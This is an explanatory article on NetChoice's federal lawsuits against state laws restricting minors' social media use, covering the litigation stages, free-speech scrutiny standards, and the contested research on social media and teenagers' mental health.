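# NetChoice lawsuits over state social media laws and the disputed evidence of harm to minors

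## What are these lawsuits, and what must a state prove?

NetChoice is a trade association in Washington, D.C., whose members include Meta, Google, Snap and X. Since 2023 it has repeatedly sued states to block laws that restrict minors' use of social media or require companies to redesign their sites for young users. Legislators passed these laws because they think social media damages teenagers' mental health. NetChoice argues that the sites carry speech, that the First Amendment protects minors' speech as well as adults', and that the states have not shown the harm they allege. Researchers also disagree about that harm, so federal judges have had to decide how much evidence a state needs before it may restrict speech to protect children's health.

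### The parties

According to NetChoice's *About Us*, the group began with the backing of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce, and for years it mostly lobbied and testified on matters like sales tax and spyware. In an early case similar to the present ones, it sued Maine over a law on how minors could use online services and won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. NetChoice's membership still reflects its commercial origins. The members listed before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the appeal over Ohio's law, included Airbnb, Lyft, PayPal and Waymo as well as Meta, Snap and TikTok. This mix matters in court because a state can ask which of these companies a social media law covers at all. Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation* describes a conservative-leaning group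 that also challenges laws in Democratic states.

NetChoice asserts its members' right to choose and arrange what they publish. It also asserts the rights of their users, including minors, which requires third-party standing, or permission to assert someone else's rights. Most courts have granted it, but others doubt that companies that earn money from teenagers' attention can represent those teenagers.

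NetChoice often sues alongside the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group more than fifty years old. CCIA reports that its litigation has expanded significantly since 2021, as states passed more laws on social media. The two groups sued together over Florida's and Texas's restrictions on minors, and CCIA has challenged laws in Texas and Utah that require app stores to check users' ages and obtain parental consent.

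The defendant is nearly always the state's attorney general. The Constitution generally bars private suits against a state itself in federal court, so challengers sue the official who would enforce the law. The cases are therefore named after these officials (Yost in Ohio, Carr in Georgia, Uthmeier in Florida), and the names change after elections. Virginia's case began against Jason Miyares, a Republican, and became *NetChoice v. Jones* when Jay Jones, a Democrat, took office in January 2026. Jones continued to defend the law.

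These laws have support from both parties well beyond Virginia. In December 2025 the Florida Attorney General's Office, in its *Brief of Florida, 27 Other States, and the District of Columbia* (2025), backed Virginia on behalf of a coalition it called bipartisan. Florida's lawyers accused the platforms of concealing what they know about their effects on children, and accused NetChoice of turning the First Amendment into "an absolute regulatory immunity." They also noted that more than 40 states have separately sued the platforms for harming children.

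### Four kinds of law

Many of the laws bar sites from giving a minor an account without a parent's consent, or set a minimum age. Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act, which the governor signed in July 2023, requires consent. It covers sites that children are likely to use and where users can interact, build a profile, list their connections and post things for others to see. Before a child under 16 opens an account, the company must get a parent's consent by one of several approved methods and give the parent a list of the site's moderation features. Without consent, it must deny the child access. The fines start at up to $1,000 a day and reach $10,000 a day after 90 days. Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that a company may take a child's word about age, while Georgia and Virginia require companies to check.

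Other laws let minors have accounts but limit how long they can use a site or how the site works. Virginia's Senate Bill 854, which the legislature passed unanimously, limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each service, unless a parent raises or lowers the limit. The attorney general must give a company 30 days to correct a violation before seeking penalties of $7,500 per violation.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 is the best-known law with a duty to assess risk. Before launching a feature that children were likely to use, a company had to assess in writing whether it could harm them or lead them to harmful content, and then make a plan to reduce the risks. Press accounts tend to describe the act as a privacy law because it also required stronger default settings for young users.

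The newest kind of lawsuit challenges mandatory health warnings. New York's S4505 will require sites to show users state-written messages that discourage use. NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026, objecting in its announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), that the state is forcing companies to act as its mouthpieces. NetChoice calls such notices "censorship labels" and lists similar cases against California and Minnesota.

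Unlike consent rules and time limits, requirements for warnings or written risk assessments don't restrict a minor's access to a site. Companies object to these requirements because they force them to say something they don't want to say. Lawyers call this compelled disclosure, and courts apply partly separate rules to it.

### From complaint to judgment

Ohio's case is a useful guide because it went through almost every stage a lawsuit can. According to NetChoice's timeline, the group filed its complaint, which sets out the claim and asks for a remedy, on January 5, 2024, ten days before the law was due to take effect. NetChoice also asked for emergency relief. Within three days the judge issued a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are for a few weeks. On February 12 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement of the law during the lawsuit.

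To get a preliminary injunction, a challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later ruling can repair, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In free speech cases, showing a likely win usually settles the other requirements, because courts treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable. A ruling at this stage is therefore a prediction about how the case will end. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the one-hour limit, writing that the law was "likely not narrowly tailored." She did not hold that it was unconstitutional, and she could still reach a different conclusion in a later ruling.

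These predictions rest on thin evidence because there is no time to gather more. NetChoice asked for the Virginia injunction on November 17, 2025. The judge heard argument in January and ruled on February 27. The medical evidence she described came from one pediatrician's written declaration, and NetChoice did not dispute its accuracy. Experts at this stage usually testify in writing, under oath, without cross-examination.

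The losing side may appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. A state that loses will often also ask for a stay, which suspends the lower court's ruling so that the state can enforce the law during the appeal. A divided appeals court denied Virginia's request for a stay in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Mississippi obtained a stay that let it enforce its parental-consent law, and the Supreme Court declined to lift that stay in 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome because he thought NetChoice had not shown enough on the balance of harms, but he wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. News that a state "may enforce" a law can therefore be very weak evidence that the law is constitutional.

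If nobody settles, the case ends in a final judgment. This may follow a trial, but a judge can also grant summary judgment without one when the two sides have no real dispute about the facts that matter. Ohio's case ended that way in April 2025, with a permanent injunction for NetChoice. A judge on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit pointed out that the parties had agreed to skip expert testimony and discovery (the stage at which each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses). Even the final judgment rested largely on papers from the first weeks of the case.

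Ohio appealed, and in June 2026 the appeals court reversed the final judgment, though NetChoice's case page describes the ruling as the loss of a preliminary injunction. The law is still not in force. NetChoice's *Litigation Center* reports that the court later agreed to put its decision on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to take the case, and in October 2026 NetChoice was still preparing that request. Nearly three years after the complaint, no court had heard a witness testify about whether Ohio's law addresses a real harm.

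### What kind of challenge, and how strict a test

NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues instead that the law is unconstitutional as applied to that company. This requires detailed facts about one site, and a win protects only the party that brought the challenge. A facial win can remove the law altogether, so courts require more. Outside free speech cases, the challenger must show that the law has no valid applications. In speech cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, but this requires giving the court some account of everything the law covers. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reported that Georgia won its appeal on that point in October 2026.

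The court then decides the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the state must offer. The level depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies differently depending on what speech says or is about. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most content-neutral burdens on speech face intermediate scrutiny, under which the interest need only be important and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Both tests require narrow tailoring, a fit between the law and the harm it addresses, but strict scrutiny requires a much closer fit.

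States sometimes argue for a test that is easier to meet than either of these. Ohio argued that its law regulated contracts with children, so the state needed only a rational reason for it. The court rejected that argument because a child who cannot sign the contract cannot use the site.

Exemptions are usually what make these laws content-based, since a time limit itself applies whatever the teenager is watching. Virginia's law exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or e-commerce, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reasoned that an official would have to look at what a site is about to know whether the law covered it. The law also exempted material that a provider selects, such as the programs on a streaming service. Virginia explained that its legislature had relied on medical studies, and that hours of a children's cartoon do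 not raise the same worries as hours of scrolling on Instagram. The judge took this explanation as proof that the state favored some speakers because of what they say, which helped subject the law to the harder test.

### Three rules about evidence

Neither level of scrutiny specifies how much scientific evidence a state must present. To argue how much is enough, both sides cite older Supreme Court decisions, none of them about social media.

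NetChoice relies most on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court said a state must identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech is actually necessary to solve it. California conceded that it could not show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to minors. Courts had already rejected the state's studies, most of which had admitted flaws in method. The studies showed at best a correlation between the games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the minutes after play, and these effects were about the same as those of other violent media. California argued that a legislature may make its own prediction when psychologists disagree. The Court rejected that argument because the state bears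 the risk of uncertainty under strict scrutiny, so ambiguous proof is not enough.

The phrase "direct causal link" in *Brown* comes from the Court's description of what California had admitted, and the opinion gives several other reasons why the evidence fell short. People nonetheless cite the case as though it required every state to prove such a link. NetChoice reads *Brown* to mean that correlation can never satisfy strict scrutiny. A state can answer that California lost because its particular record was poor, and that better correlational research on more serious harms might be enough. The opinion leaves room for that answer, though its sentence about ambiguous proof makes the argument difficult.

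The decisions most useful to the states concern cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise lose their audience and decline. Cable companies argued that the rule burdened their speech. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court treated the rule as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under the leading opinion, courts owe substantial deference to a legislature's predictions if it has drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. The Court still thought too many facts were in dispute, so it sent the case back. After eighteen more months of fact-finding, the case returned to the Court, which upheld the rule by five votes to four in 1997. The majority asked whether Congress could reasonably have believed its prediction on the evidence it had, not whether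 the prediction was right.

*Turner* concerned deference to Congress, and the states want the same deference for their own legislatures. A larger obstacle for them is that the Court limited *Turner* in *Brown*. California had cited *Turner*, and the Court replied that the case involved a content-neutral rule and a test that is easier for the government to meet.

The third rule comes from a campaign finance case, *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), in which the Court said that the evidence a state needs will "vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised." Challengers to Missouri's contribution limits argued that the state had no real proof that large donations corrupted its politics. The state had little more than a legislator's sworn statement, some newspaper stories and a lopsided popular vote for limits. The Court found this sufficient because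 the idea that large donations can corrupt was neither new nor far-fetched. Courts do not apply full strict scrutiny to contribution limits. The lead opinion in the Ohio social media appeal did apply strict scrutiny, but it still measured the state's evidence by this sliding scale.

### One law under each rule

Suppose a state bars everyone under 16 from social media between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Its legislature has held hearings and collected ten surveys, all of which found that teenagers who use social media late at night report more symptoms of depression than those who do not. Nobody has run an experiment. The surveys fit two explanations equally well: late scrolling deprives teenagers of sleep and lowers their mood, or depressed teenagers cannot sleep and reach for their phones.

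If the law exempts news sites, it is probably content-based, which means strict scrutiny applies and the judge turns to *Brown*. The state cannot show which theory is true, and it bears the risk of that uncertainty. On the usual reading of *Brown*, the state loses before the court considers whether a curfew is the right remedy.

Without the exemption, the same law has a fair claim to be content-neutral. Under *Turner*, the judge then asks only whether legislators could reasonably infer from the surveys and hearings that late use does harm. They probably could, since lost sleep is a plausible cause. The judge may find the other theory more likely and still accept theirs. Deleting the exemption, which had nothing to do with depression, lets the state show enough evidence of harm with the same ten surveys.

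Under *Shrink Missouri*, how much evidence a state needs depends heavily on how it words the harm. Ten surveys may be enough to support the claim that staying up late harms children, which parents have long believed. The same surveys look weak as support for the claim that recommendation algorithms cause clinical depression, which is newer and less obvious. The rule does not specify which description a judge should use.

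How a judge handles disputed evidence also depends on the stage of the case. When a party requests a preliminary injunction, the judge has to predict who is likely to win from whatever the parties have filed. At summary judgment, a real disagreement between experts can be a reason to hold a trial before ruling for either side. The Supreme Court sent *Turner* back to the lower court for that reason in 1994.

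A state can lose even when the judge accepts its evidence of harm. In Virginia, the judge accepted the pediatrician's account of addiction, anxiety and self-harm, and found the state's interest in protecting children compelling. She still blocked the law because it made every adult prove their age and because the state had less restrictive options, such as advertising existing parental controls. She thought the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too.

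### The 2025 decision on age checks

The Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* encouraged the states, because it weakened one of the strongest arguments against social media laws, that age checks burden adults. The case concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court had been suspicious of such checks in earlier internet cases, but it upheld this law by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. It held that the checks burden adults' protected speech only incidentally and applied intermediate scrutiny. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories* on the technology blog Techdirt, say they warned at the time that the ruling would reach beyond adult sites. In July 2026 the Court let Texas enforce its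 app-store law, which requires parental consent before minors download apps, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. It is less clear whether the 2025 reasoning covers ordinary speech. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from FIRE, a free-speech group critical of the decision, ties the easier test to material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. Minors do have a right to follow the news or watch a long church service on YouTube, and a consent rule or a time limit restricts that too. The Virginia judge also cited *Free Speech Coalition*, but for its statement that a law survives strict scrutiny only in extraordinary circumstances.

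## What does the research on social media and teenagers' mental health show?

Teenagers who use social media heavily report more depression, on average, than those who use it lightly. Researchers mainly disagree about how much of that difference social media causes, and in which teenagers. Most studies record hours and symptoms without changing anyone's habits, and the best-known experiments that did change habits enrolled adults.

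### The Surgeon General's advisory

States defending these laws cite *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* more than any other document. Vivek Murthy, then the U.S. Surgeon General, issued it in May 2023, and lawyers on both sides call it the advisory. An advisory is a public statement that draws attention to an urgent health problem and recommends what to do about it. It has no legal force, and this one contains no new research. Murthy's office searched for published studies, asked experts to suggest others, and told readers that the result was not an exhaustive review.

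Murthy wrote that social media may benefit some young people, but that there are "ample indicators" it can also carry "a profound risk of harm." He added that nobody yet had enough evidence to say whether it is "sufficiently safe" for them. Regulators reason similarly about new drugs, which they hold back until the maker shows they are safe. Under strict scrutiny, however, doubt counts against the state, so a judge could accept the whole advisory and still rule against a state that relied on it.

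The advisory also includes most of the objections to its evidence. Murthy's office wrote that most of the research was correlational, that much of it concerned adults or young adults, and that the results varied. It added that effects might run in both directions, with social media worsening depression and depression leading teenagers to use social media, and that companies had withheld data that independent researchers needed.

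Murthy's office also cited evidence of benefits. In surveys, 80% of adolescents said social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 67% said it gives them people who can support them through tough times. Studies suggested that gay and transgender teenagers find support online from others like them. But when asked about body image, 46% of those aged 13 to 17 said social media makes them feel worse, 14% said it makes them feel better, and 40% said neither.

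Murthy still urged lawmakers and companies to act immediately, arguing that children could not wait years for better studies. In 2024 he called for warning labels on social media sites.

### What follows from hours of use

The advisory's most striking figure comes from a study of 6,595 U.S. adolescents aged 12 to 15. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. The researchers followed the same adolescents over time and adjusted for their mental health at the start, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects teenagers who were already depressed. A third factor, such as trouble at home, could still have led to both heavy use and later depression.

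The advisory doesn't give the underlying rates, so "double the risk" could mean a rise from 5 teenagers in 100 to 10, or from 20 to 40. It then reports that 8th and 10th graders average 3.5 hours a day on social media. Together, the two figures suggest that ordinary use doubles a teenager's risk, which follows only if the hours cause the harm.

The advisory also cites *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2019), which analyzed data on 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in Britain. Compared with girls who used social media for one to three hours a day, girls who used it for three to five hours had depressive symptom scores 26% higher, and girls who used it for five hours or more had scores 50% higher. For boys, the differences were 21% and 35%. These percentages compare questionnaire scores, so they don't mean that 50% more girls had depression.

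The British researchers also examined how social media might cause harm. Heavier users reported more online harassment, worse sleep, lower self-esteem and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, and teenagers who reported those problems had more depressive symptoms. But the data describe teenagers at a single age, so, like the ten surveys behind the imagined curfew, they can't show whether heavier use led to the problems or the problems led to heavier use. In the advisory's summary, greater use "predicted" these problems, but only in the statistical sense, because the researchers did not measure use first and the problems later.

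### Paying adults to stay away

An experiment can settle the direction of cause and effect. If researchers choose at random who gives up social media, the two groups should differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference in mood probably comes from giving it up.

In a trial published in 2020, Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The advisory puts the gain in well-being at about 25 to 40% of what people get from psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. This is good evidence that Facebook lowered the participants' well-being. But they were adults, and the main sample included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would leave it for a month for $102. People who badly needed Facebook, for company or for other reasons, would have been less likely to take the money. The participants also knew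 which group they were in, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

The advisory also cites a smaller trial in which college students limited social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks and became less depressed. Those who began with the most severe depression improved their scores by more than 35%. People who enter a study at a low point often improve anyway, so this figure means little without a comparison to similar students who didn't limit their use.

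Newer experiments with the same kind of cap had different results. In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reported on four experiments with more than 870 participants in total, both university students and others. Researchers told some participants to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and the cap did not improve their mental health. The result is hard to interpret because most of those participants exceeded the cap. Cutting back may not help, or too few people may have cut back to show whether it does. Either way, the result is evidence against voluntary limits. It is weaker evidence about a law like Virginia's, which would require the company to enforce the one-hour limit.

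Some people may benefit more than others from using their phones less. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a *JAMA Pediatrics* study of young adults, not minors, which suggests that cutting back may help those who use social media often and already have symptoms of depression or anxiety.

### Facebook arrives on campus

The strongest causal evidence in the advisory comes from Facebook's staged rollout to colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years, and students needed an email address from a college that had access to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates on which 775 colleges got access with a national survey of students' health that ran from 2000 to 2008. Their main analysis used 359,827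 responses.

Their method compares the change in students' mental health at colleges that got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose 25% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 28% afterward, while at a college without Facebook the share rises from 25% to 26%. The method attributes one point of the first college's increase to whatever was happening everywhere and the other two to Facebook. Permanent differences between colleges cancel out, which matters because Facebook went first to selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. The method fails if mental health at those colleges would have worsened faster even without Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues checked the semesters before Facebook arrived and found no sign that trends at the colleges were diverging.

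After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers usually call an effect below 0.2 small. The authors estimated that this effect was about 22% as large as that of losing a job.

To turn the index into cases of illness, Braghieri and colleagues gave more than 500 other students both the survey's questions and standard screening questionnaires. They used the answers to predict who in the large survey would have screened positive. They estimated that Facebook raised the share of students with depression by about two percentage points from a baseline of 25%, and the share with an anxiety disorder by about two points from 16%. The advisory correctly gives these results as increases of 9% and 12% "over baseline," but a reader could mistake the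 first figure for nine more depressed students in every hundred instead of two.

The harm was greatest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits made them more likely to develop mental illness. Diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants also rose in this group. Across all students, the rise in diagnoses was too small to distinguish from chance. Students who lived off campus or were outside fraternities and sororities also did worse, which the researchers took as a sign that Facebook hurt people by showing them how much fun others seemed to be having.

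Braghieri and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from the result. The survey didn't record which students used Facebook, although about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. All the respondents were college students, and Facebook in 2005 had no stream of recommended videos. Today's apps could be worse for their users, or people could have learned to cope with them. Murthy's office reasoned that if college students suffered this much, younger children with less developed brains might suffer more. That is plausible, but the study has no data on younger children to test it.

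### The National Academies report

Seven months after the advisory, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the U.S. government on science, reviewed much of the same research. In its report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), first released in December 2023, the committee wrote that the literature "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee did not find that social media is harmless, and it listed several ways it can do harm, including lost sleep and unhealthy comparison with others.

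One reason was that social media use has small average associations with both good and bad outcomes. The largest review the committee discussed, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 200 papers, found that people who used social media more were slightly more anxious and depressed but also felt slightly more connected to others.

Another reason was that even studies that follow teenagers for years can mislead. The National Academies committee gave the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and turns to social media for comfort. Because the distress may take months to show, a researcher would see heavy use first and depression later, and might wrongly conclude that social media caused the depression. Income can also mislead, since teenagers from the richest families tend to use social media less and have other advantages. And because nearly every teenager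 has an account, researchers have few non-users to compare them with.

The committee considered broad restrictions on young people's access "neither practical nor desirable." It preferred common standards for how companies design their sites and what they disclose. It agreed with Murthy that company secrecy held research back, but thought some of the companies' reasons for it were valid, since the same data could be used for surveillance or blackmail. *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) asked companies to open their data because some questions can't be answered without the platforms' cooperation.

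Murthy and the committee mostly agreed about the evidence but disagreed about what to do while it remained weak. Jason Nagata, a pediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, who was not on the committee, told GovTech that parents and policymakers have to decide now, "even in the absence of the highest quality evidence." Other specialists in adolescent mental health also objected to waiting.

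### Haidt, Twenge and their critics

The best-known advocates of the view that social media caused a mental health crisis are Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024). They first point to timing. Depression and self-harm among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media came to dominate teenagers' social lives, and the rise was steepest among girls, who use social media more. Young adults showed a similar trend. Braghieri and colleagues cite a survey in which the number of people aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Haidt and Twenge argue that their explanation fits the timing, the sex difference and the similar trends in other countries better than any rival explanation.

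Haidt also has an explanation for the small effects. He thinks social media harms teenagers as a group by replacing the time they used to spend together, so an experiment that removes one person at a time would understate the harm. A girl who quits alone gains little, because her friends are still online and she misses what they say to each other. He favors a minimum age of 16 because, in his view, the remedy would have to cover everyone at once.

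The Facebook study is a partial test of this, because it measured the effect on whole campuses, including students who never joined. If Haidt is right, that effect should be clearly larger than the effect in the trial that paid individuals to quit. Braghieri and colleagues compared the two and found them similar, at 0.07 standard deviations for severe depression on the campuses and 0.09 for feeling depressed in the trial. They took the similarity as a sign that the harm comes mainly from a person's own use, but cautioned that the two studies differ in many other ways. The result doesn't favor Haidt, though the comparison is a weak test of his view.

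Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024 and objected that he had mistaken correlation for cause. In her reading of the research, young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. She also worries that, if Haidt is wrong, a campaign against phones could draw attention from causes with better evidence behind them, like poverty and violence. Some later work fits both her explanation and Haidt's. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, a 2025 study of 3,340 British adolescents by a group that included Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, found that those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media than those without one. Those with anxiety or depression also compared themselves with others more.

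Orben and Przybylski, psychologists at Cambridge and Oxford, are known for a more technical criticism. A researcher with a large survey must make dozens of choices, such as which questions measure well-being and which background factors to adjust for, and different choices can produce almost any answer. In 2019 they analyzed three large surveys using every defensible combination of choices and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' well-being. *Connected but at Risk*, a 2025 review that takes the psychiatric risks seriously, cites that upper limit and calls the average associations trivially small.

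Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, goes furthest. In Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, he writes that time on social media has "basically zero" value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. He compares the alarm with the earlier one over violent video games, and thinks the evidence is weaker this time: for a while most studies did seem to link games with aggression, until better ones failed to find the effect, whereas research on social media never produced consistent results at all. (Video games were the subject of *Brown*, so the comparison is a familiar one to lawyers.)

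The sharpest exchange was over experiments. Ferguson pooled 27 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed studies lasting a day or a week with studies lasting several weeks. Heavy users who stop may feel worse at first, as smokers do, so the short studies could offset real improvements in the longer ones. When they analyzed the longer experiments separately, they found a benefit. Their objection is reasonable, but they chose the cutoff between short and long studies after seeing the results, and the four newer experiments with daily caps are some evidence against it.

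### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect can be tiny while a few people suffer badly, so a figure like 0.4% doesn't settle the question, although critics often treat it as if it does.

Suppose 1,000 students have depression scores that form a bell curve, and a doctor would call the highest-scoring 250 depressed. If the average score rose by 0.085 standard deviations after social media arrived, as it did with Facebook, the increase could have happened in at least two ways.

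In one version, every student's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. Nobody would notice a change that small, but it moves about 28 students from just below the doctor's cutoff to above it.

In the other version, 915 students are unaffected and the remaining 85 get worse by a full standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to a score worse than about 84% of the others had at the start. The average is the same (85 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.085), and about 32 students cross the line.

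Researchers could not distinguish these two worlds by comparing average scores, and if they counted depressed students, they would find 278 in one and 282 in the other. If they compared these 1,000 students with 1,000 similar students who had no social media, they would report in both cases that social media explained about 0.2% of the differences in scores, half the maximum Orben and Przybylski found.

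Now suppose that 100 of the 915 were lonely, find friends online and improve by half a standard deviation each. The average harm falls from 0.085 to 0.035, even though the 85 are as badly off as before. The National Academies committee had this in mind when it wrote that pooled results leave "ample room" for good and bad experiences to disappear.

The arithmetic shows only that such a minority could exist, and evidence that it does is patchier. In the Facebook study, the most susceptible students fared worst. The National Academies committee also cites a Dutch study that questioned adolescents six times a day for three weeks. It found no overall link between social media and self-esteem, which the committee took as further evidence that social media's influence varies widely from one teenager to another. No study has yet given legislators a reliable way to identify the 85 in advance. A law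 that covers all 1,000 students also restricts the 815 who felt nothing and the 100 who were better off.

### Ages of greater sensitivity

Age might be one way to find the teenagers most at risk. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), by Orben and colleagues, used large British surveys that asked adolescents how many hours they spent on social media on a normal weekday, and how happy they were with things like their friends, their looks and their life as a whole. Heavier use predicted a later drop in life satisfaction among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Murthy's office and the National Academies committee both cited the finding, and the committee complained that researchers too often lump all adolescents together or divide them at convenient ages. Legislators do this too when they set an age limit of 16, which covers both age ranges along with several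 years in which the link is weaker.

Two studies published in 2026 also point to the early teens. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* used annual surveys of 1,195 students in Melbourne. After adjustment for other differences, students who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than an hour. The difference was 6.3 students in every 100, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 9.9. A legislator could fairly call that substantial, and it is easier to interpret than the advisory's "double the risk" because it is a number of teenagers rather than a ratio. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

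*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils at 31 London schools. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social networks at age 11 or 12 had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, and 40% higher odds of more severe anxiety, than those who spent half an hour or less.

Both groups of researchers relied on teenagers' reports of their own use, which people are poor at estimating. Unhappy teenagers might also overestimate their hours. A 2025 U.S. study, *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, compared self-reports with use logged by an app on the phone. Higher use on either measure was associated with slightly more behavior problems, but the standardized association was 0.12 for self-reported use and 0.07 for logged use over the same weeks. The ranges of uncertainty overlap,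 so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a good part of the link found in older surveys comes from their reliance on self-reports.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Since the advisory, researchers have filled one of the gaps it named, the shortage of studies that follow young adolescents over time. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), by Nagata and colleagues, drew on four annual surveys of 11,876 U.S. children who were 9 or 10 at the start. Solomon (2025) reported in *Higher Social Media Use Tied to Subsequent Depressive Symptoms in Youth* that children who used social media more had more depressive symptoms later.

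In March 2026, Teague and colleagues pooled up to 153 such studies in *JAMA Pediatrics* and found that young people who used social media more went on to have more depression, self-injury, substance use and behavior problems. The correlations ran from 0.09 to 0.21, according to HealthDay (2026). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and squaring it gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 1% to 4%. The outcomes also included problematic internet use, which is hard to separate from heavy social media use.

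People on both sides thought these numbers confirmed their views. *Social Media Poses Risks to Children's Mental Health, Review Concludes* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the research team as calling the risk "comparable with other modifiable lifestyle factors," naming physical inactivity and poor diet, both of which governments campaign against. One critic, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, thought the same results gave screen media "little predictive role" and suspected that flaws in the study had inflated them. *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (Epocrates, 2026) gives the critic some support, reporting that the link with depression was strongest where teenagers or their parents supplied the measurements. The link was also strongest in early adolescence, as Orben's work would suggest.

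Other long-term studies found no such effect. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed teenagers for several years and concluded that time spent on social media or gaming was not "a major causal factor" in their mental health difficulties, according to MediaCat's *Study: Social media and gaming don't endanger teen mental health*. In January 2026, Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* presented new research as proof that Haidt was wrong, which overstates what can be concluded from finding no average effect.

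Many researchers no longer focus on hours of screen time. *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), a technical report published in *Pediatrics* in February, calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" and points to the policies and commercial incentives that shape what children encounter online. Other researchers study compulsive use, which a teenager can't control. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, described a five-year study of more than 11,000 U.S. adolescents. Compulsive use and depression appeared to worsen each other in the middle teens, especially among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety.

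If that finding holds up, Murthy's office was right to suspect that effects run both ways, and Haidt and Odgers are each partly right about depressed girls. It would also support rules on features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, more than a rule requiring a parent's permission for every child's account. But the researchers observed these teenagers rather than experimenting on them, so something else in the girls' lives could be causing both problems.

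Nobody has yet published a large randomized trial in which whole groups of minors cut back on social media together. Such a trial would address the complaint that past trials used adults, as well as Haidt's complaint that they took people off social media one at a time. Orben is co-leading a trial in Bradford, England, that reduces social media use. Several countries have also banned social media for children under 16, and researchers can compare teenagers there before and after the bans, much as Braghieri and colleagues did with Facebook's arrival. American courts have had to rule without results from either group trials or the bans.

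## Why did trial judges find the states' evidence insufficient?

Most of the trial judges did not find the evidence insufficient. In Arkansas, Virginia and Nebraska, federal judges accepted that social media can harm minors but blocked the states' laws because of what they covered and what they left out. In Utah, the judge ruled that the state had failed to show the harm, but added that the law would have failed even with that proof.

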